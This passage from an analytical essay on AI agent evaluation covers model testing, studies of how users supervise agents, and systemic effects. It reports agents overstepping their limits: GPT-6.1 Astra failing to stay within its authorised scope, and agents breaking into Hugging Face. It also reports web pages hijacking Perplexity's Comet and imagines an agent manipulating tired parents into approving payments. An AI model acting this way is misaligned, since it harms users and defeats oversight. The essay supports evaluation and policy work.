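A safeguard is also easy to mistake for an evaluation. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a checkout, and the AI Agent Index entry for Gemini describes training that teaches Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to recognise high-stakes actions. Both measures involve the user or are meant to protect them, but describing an approval screen does not measure the share of bad purchases that people approve on it. If the bill-paying agent's card included the line "the user confirms all new payees", readers would learn about the capability but not about the 40 approvals in a row that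 preceded the fake gardening bill.

### Did Google apply its researchers' framework to its own agents?

Google DeepMind researchers proposed the three layers, but their 2024 report on the Gemini models, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, does not evaluate an agent. Although Weidinger and colleagues again call for experiments with people and studies of society, the tests they describe for Gemini were mainly benchmarks, automated classifiers that imitate human raters, and red teaming.

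The report does describe some work closer to users. A committee reviews experiments that involve human participants. Product teams release features gradually, use trusted testers, run extra tests before entering a new country or language, and monitor feedback after launch. Monitoring of earlier models suggested that people would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so the evaluators tested answers on those topics more closely. This is a small example of evidence from use changing how a model is tested, as the framework's proponents want. But the report gives no results from the experiments or the monitoring.

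Google's later documents also concentrate on models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists benchmarks for reasoning, images and other media, tool use, and performance in several languages. Its public list, *Model cards*, shows seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, all for models, including its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. At about one card every ten days, no company could finish a six-month user study for each release.

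Harmful manipulation is the exception. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro on its research into manipulation in direct conversations between people and AI systems. Google therefore used work from the human interaction layer to design a model test, much as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. There is no public sign of an equivalent study for agents that click, buy or pay.

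Google had the highest average score of the 16 developers in Reuel and colleagues' main comparison, at 1.30 out of 3, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. Google's score is still closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result.

The framework gives a company that makes both the model and the product responsibility for the first two layers. Google makes both, so its lack of public results on how people supervise Gemini when it operates a computer falls short of its own researchers' standard. The lack of systemic results is less clearly Google's fault, because the framework gives governments and other outsiders the lead on that layer.

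### Has any agent been through all three layers?

No single agent appears to have a public evaluation at all three layers. Coding agents come closest, but different researchers supplied the parts.

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own and also ran a randomised trial with developers. Together these cover two layers for much the same model but with different agents, because the solo test used METR's scaffold and most of the developers chose Cursor Pro. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues comes nearest to the third layer, but it pooled several products, so if app downloads had risen, nobody could have attributed the rise to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

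Claude Code comes closer than most products to having been evaluated at all three layers. It has its own card, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of real sessions to study how often users let it act without approval and how often they interrupt it. Those records don't measure how well users supervise it, so to complete the second layer, Anthropic would need to know how many errors users missed. For the third, someone would have to separate Claude Code's effects on jobs or software from those of its competitors.

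Evidence about a whole class of agents is still useful. A company deciding whether to buy any coding agent can learn from METR's trial and the GitHub data together. But the company could not use them to choose between two products, and a regulator could not use them to find out which product had caused a problem.

### Studies that nobody has published

All these counts rely on public documents, so they miss tests that companies do not publish. In April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through development and assurance evaluations before release. Google had not yet published a model card for it, so a count of cards that week would have missed those evaluations. Even a published card is selective, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes such cards as a source of "essential information".

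Staufer and colleagues allow for this by writing "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The caveat matters even more for user research than for safety tests, because most large software companies employ people who watch customers use their products. Someone at OpenAI or Google has very likely watched a user approve an agent's purchase.

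The absence of a published study is stronger evidence that a developer never ran one if developers usually publish the studies they run. Suppose half of all agent developers have measured how many errors their users miss. If 80% of those would publish the result, a developer that has published nothing has a 17% chance of having done the study (0.10 / 0.60). If only 10% would publish, the chance is 47% (0.45 / 0.95), close to the initial 50%.

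Interviews suggest that the second case is closer to the truth for sensitive topics. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues spoke to ten people at companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that firms leave out environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. Others cited too few staff or no good method for the topic, which would mean there was nothing to publish. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, and the questions concerned models more than agents.

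If a developer hasn't published a user study, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't run one. But unpublished results can't reassure anyone outside the company. If the app company knows that parents miss 15% of fake invoices but doesn't publish the figure, it can improve the approval screen, but a household can't use the figure to choose between two agents. Only the company can end the uncertainty, and it could do so without revealing much about its product.

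### One agent, several firms

The framework expects the model's developer and the application's developer to lead on different layers, although Weidinger and colleagues note that one organisation often fills both roles. For many agents, the two are separate organisations. According to Staufer and colleagues, only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models, and most other products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

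The four agent-specific cards fit this pattern. Each comes from a company that makes both the model and the agent built on it, so one company can test the whole product and is responsible for the result. These companies are also among the richest developers, so money could also explain the pattern. Four cards are too few to separate the two explanations.

HubSpot, which sells business software, shares the work of building its Breeze agents with its customers. HubSpot supplies templates and connects them to models from OpenAI. Customers, such as a small travel agency, fill in the instructions and decide which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot can't anticipate what every customer will build, while customers can't inspect the underlying model. HubSpot had an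 outside firm try to break into the product but has not published the method or results.

The framework would make HubSpot responsible for evaluating human interaction. However, the travel agency, which probably has no researchers, writes the instructions and turns approvals on or off, so in practice it determines much of what happens to users. Travellers may not know they are dealing with an AI agent, since 21 of the 30 products in the Index had no documented practice of telling people this by default.

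Testing every version in advance is also impractical. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different companies. A platform that offered five models and ten optional tools would allow 5,120 combinations (5 × 2¹⁰). At 200 test runs each, that is about a million runs, without counting differences in customers' instructions. The platform can reasonably test the most common and most dangerous combinations, such as those that can send money, but only the customer can test its own setup.

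The main weakness in evaluating the bill-paying agent would be that a change at one firm can invalidate another's evidence. Suppose the AI laboratory releases a new version of its model that makes fewer mistakes but also asks for approval less often. The laboratory reports an improvement in its card. The app company may not notice that its study of approvals, which used the old version, no longer describes the product. Banks see more disputed payments but can't tell which of them an agent made. Even if each party had done its own evaluation properly, households would be using a combination that nobody had tested.

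Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone could falsely reassure buyers and regulators. To prevent this, the framework's division of labour should at least add a duty for whoever sells the configured agent to test it from end to end, and to repeat the test when a supplier changes a part. The supplier should have to announce the change. Weidinger and Isaac also give designated public authorities a role in checking how products work for their users, which would help households, who can't run their own studies.

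Outsiders already do some of this work without any formal role. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which works with little supervision. But in 2025, security researchers found several ways for web pages to hijack it. Such researchers can test a browser agent because anyone can install it, but they can't see how thousands of other people use it.

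### Results that changed a decision

Weidinger and colleagues say evaluation must be able to affect what a company does, and ask that results reach decision-makers before a release. The strongest recent example of an evaluation affecting a release supports testing the agent itself. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

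That harmful-action result apparently stopped a flagship product, and developers can fairly cite it as evidence that their tests are not only for show. It is still unclear how much the tests influence decisions on their own, because this decision came about two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. After an incident of that size, OpenAI might have judged the same test scores more strictly than it would have a year earlier. Knowing OpenAI's threshold would help to answer this, but the reported account does not include one.

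Google has added harmful manipulation, a risk from the human interaction layer, to its rules for releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of four areas of risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which Google expects a model could contribute to severe harm without further protection. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a process that runs from identifying a risk to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a result on manipulation could, in principle, delay a model's release.

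There is no public sign that it has done so yet, and Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory. The level also covers only a narrow part of the human interaction layer. Google lists it under misuse, and it concerns large changes in people's beliefs and behaviour that could lead to severe harm. An agent that words its requests so that tired parents approve them would probably fall outside it, because nobody is misusing the agent and each loss is small.

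Evidence from customers can also lead a company to withdraw a product, though often after the harm is done. McDonald's spent several years developing an automated drive-through system with IBM. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recount that customers posted videos of its errors, including one in which it added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order, and that the company shut the system down. They also report that such systems often pass their early tests. In this case, the second-layer evidence came from customers who had not agreed to take part in any study.

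Weidinger and colleagues describe a smaller effect inside Google. A panel of senior staff reviewed early models that handled both images and text, and found that existing methods measured bias poorly across the two together. The review led to new tests. Large companies may often make such decisions, and outsiders would rarely hear of them.

### Outside evaluators and legal duties

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could reduce the problem of unpublished studies by confirming that a user study exists and that the company did not hide a bad result, even if the details stayed private. But the proposal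 was part of a plan to control the pace of development of the most advanced AI, so the evaluators may spend most of their time on dangerous capabilities. Whether they also look at approval screens will depend on the terms they get.

Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own procedures will flag a lack of user studies only if the procedures require them.

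New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it would probably cover the AI laboratory behind the bill-paying agent but not the small app company that decides when the agent asks for approval.

The EU's AI Act goes further in principle. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight and to monitor them after sale, duties that resemble the human interaction layer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the high-risk rules will now apply only from December 2027 and August 2028. The Act lists credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses, but not paying a household's bills. For general-purpose models, it relies partly on the first layer because, as Reuel and colleagues note, it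 uses benchmarks to identify models that pose a systemic risk.

Courts may hold companies accountable for their agents before regulators do. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable when its AI assistant gave a customer wrong information about fares (cited by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues). If courts apply the same reasoning to agents that act, the app company would have a financial reason to find out how its product behaves with real households. But it would also have a reason not to record the results, since a study showing that parents miss 15% of fake invoices could become evidence against it.

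Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith. This would encourage companies to publish, but if it also covered losses caused by the problems, it would remove the incentive to fix them. A reasonable compromise would stop claimants from using the mere existence of a study against a company, but still hold the company responsible for what it did after reading the results.

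### What a routine would look like in public

Weidinger and colleagues set four conditions for evaluation to have an effect. Suitable evaluations must exist, developers must run them regularly, the results must have consequences, and the tests must become more standardised and independent. The published record could show whether agent evaluation meets each condition.

For the bill-paying agent, a good release document would start with the exact combination of model and scaffold, the success rate, and the harmful-action rate with a margin of error. It would then report how many fake invoices people approved, who took part, and which version they used. It would also state what the company expected to happen to fraud across all its users, and the figure at which it would withdraw the product. Six months later, the company would publish what had happened. The forecast matters because a company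 that explains its results only afterwards can nearly always find a reason why they were acceptable.

One excellent document would not make layered evaluation routine. Researchers could check whether it has become routine by repeating the Agent Index each year with the same criteria and recording which layers each agent's evidence covers. If they found end-to-end tests for 20 of 30 products in the next edition, results with users for ten, and any follow-up on effects at scale for five, practice would have changed a great deal. The 2024 and 2025 editions used different criteria, so a trend can start only from the 2025 figures.

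The results should also include some unfavourable findings. If 30 companies published user studies and every study supported the planned release, the companies would most likely have published only the favourable ones. In a working system, a few products would be released late or with a lower spending limit because people had missed too many errors in a study. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of this kind for the first layer. No comparable public case yet exists of a developer holding back an agent because of how people used it in a trial or because of its forecast effects on everyone else.
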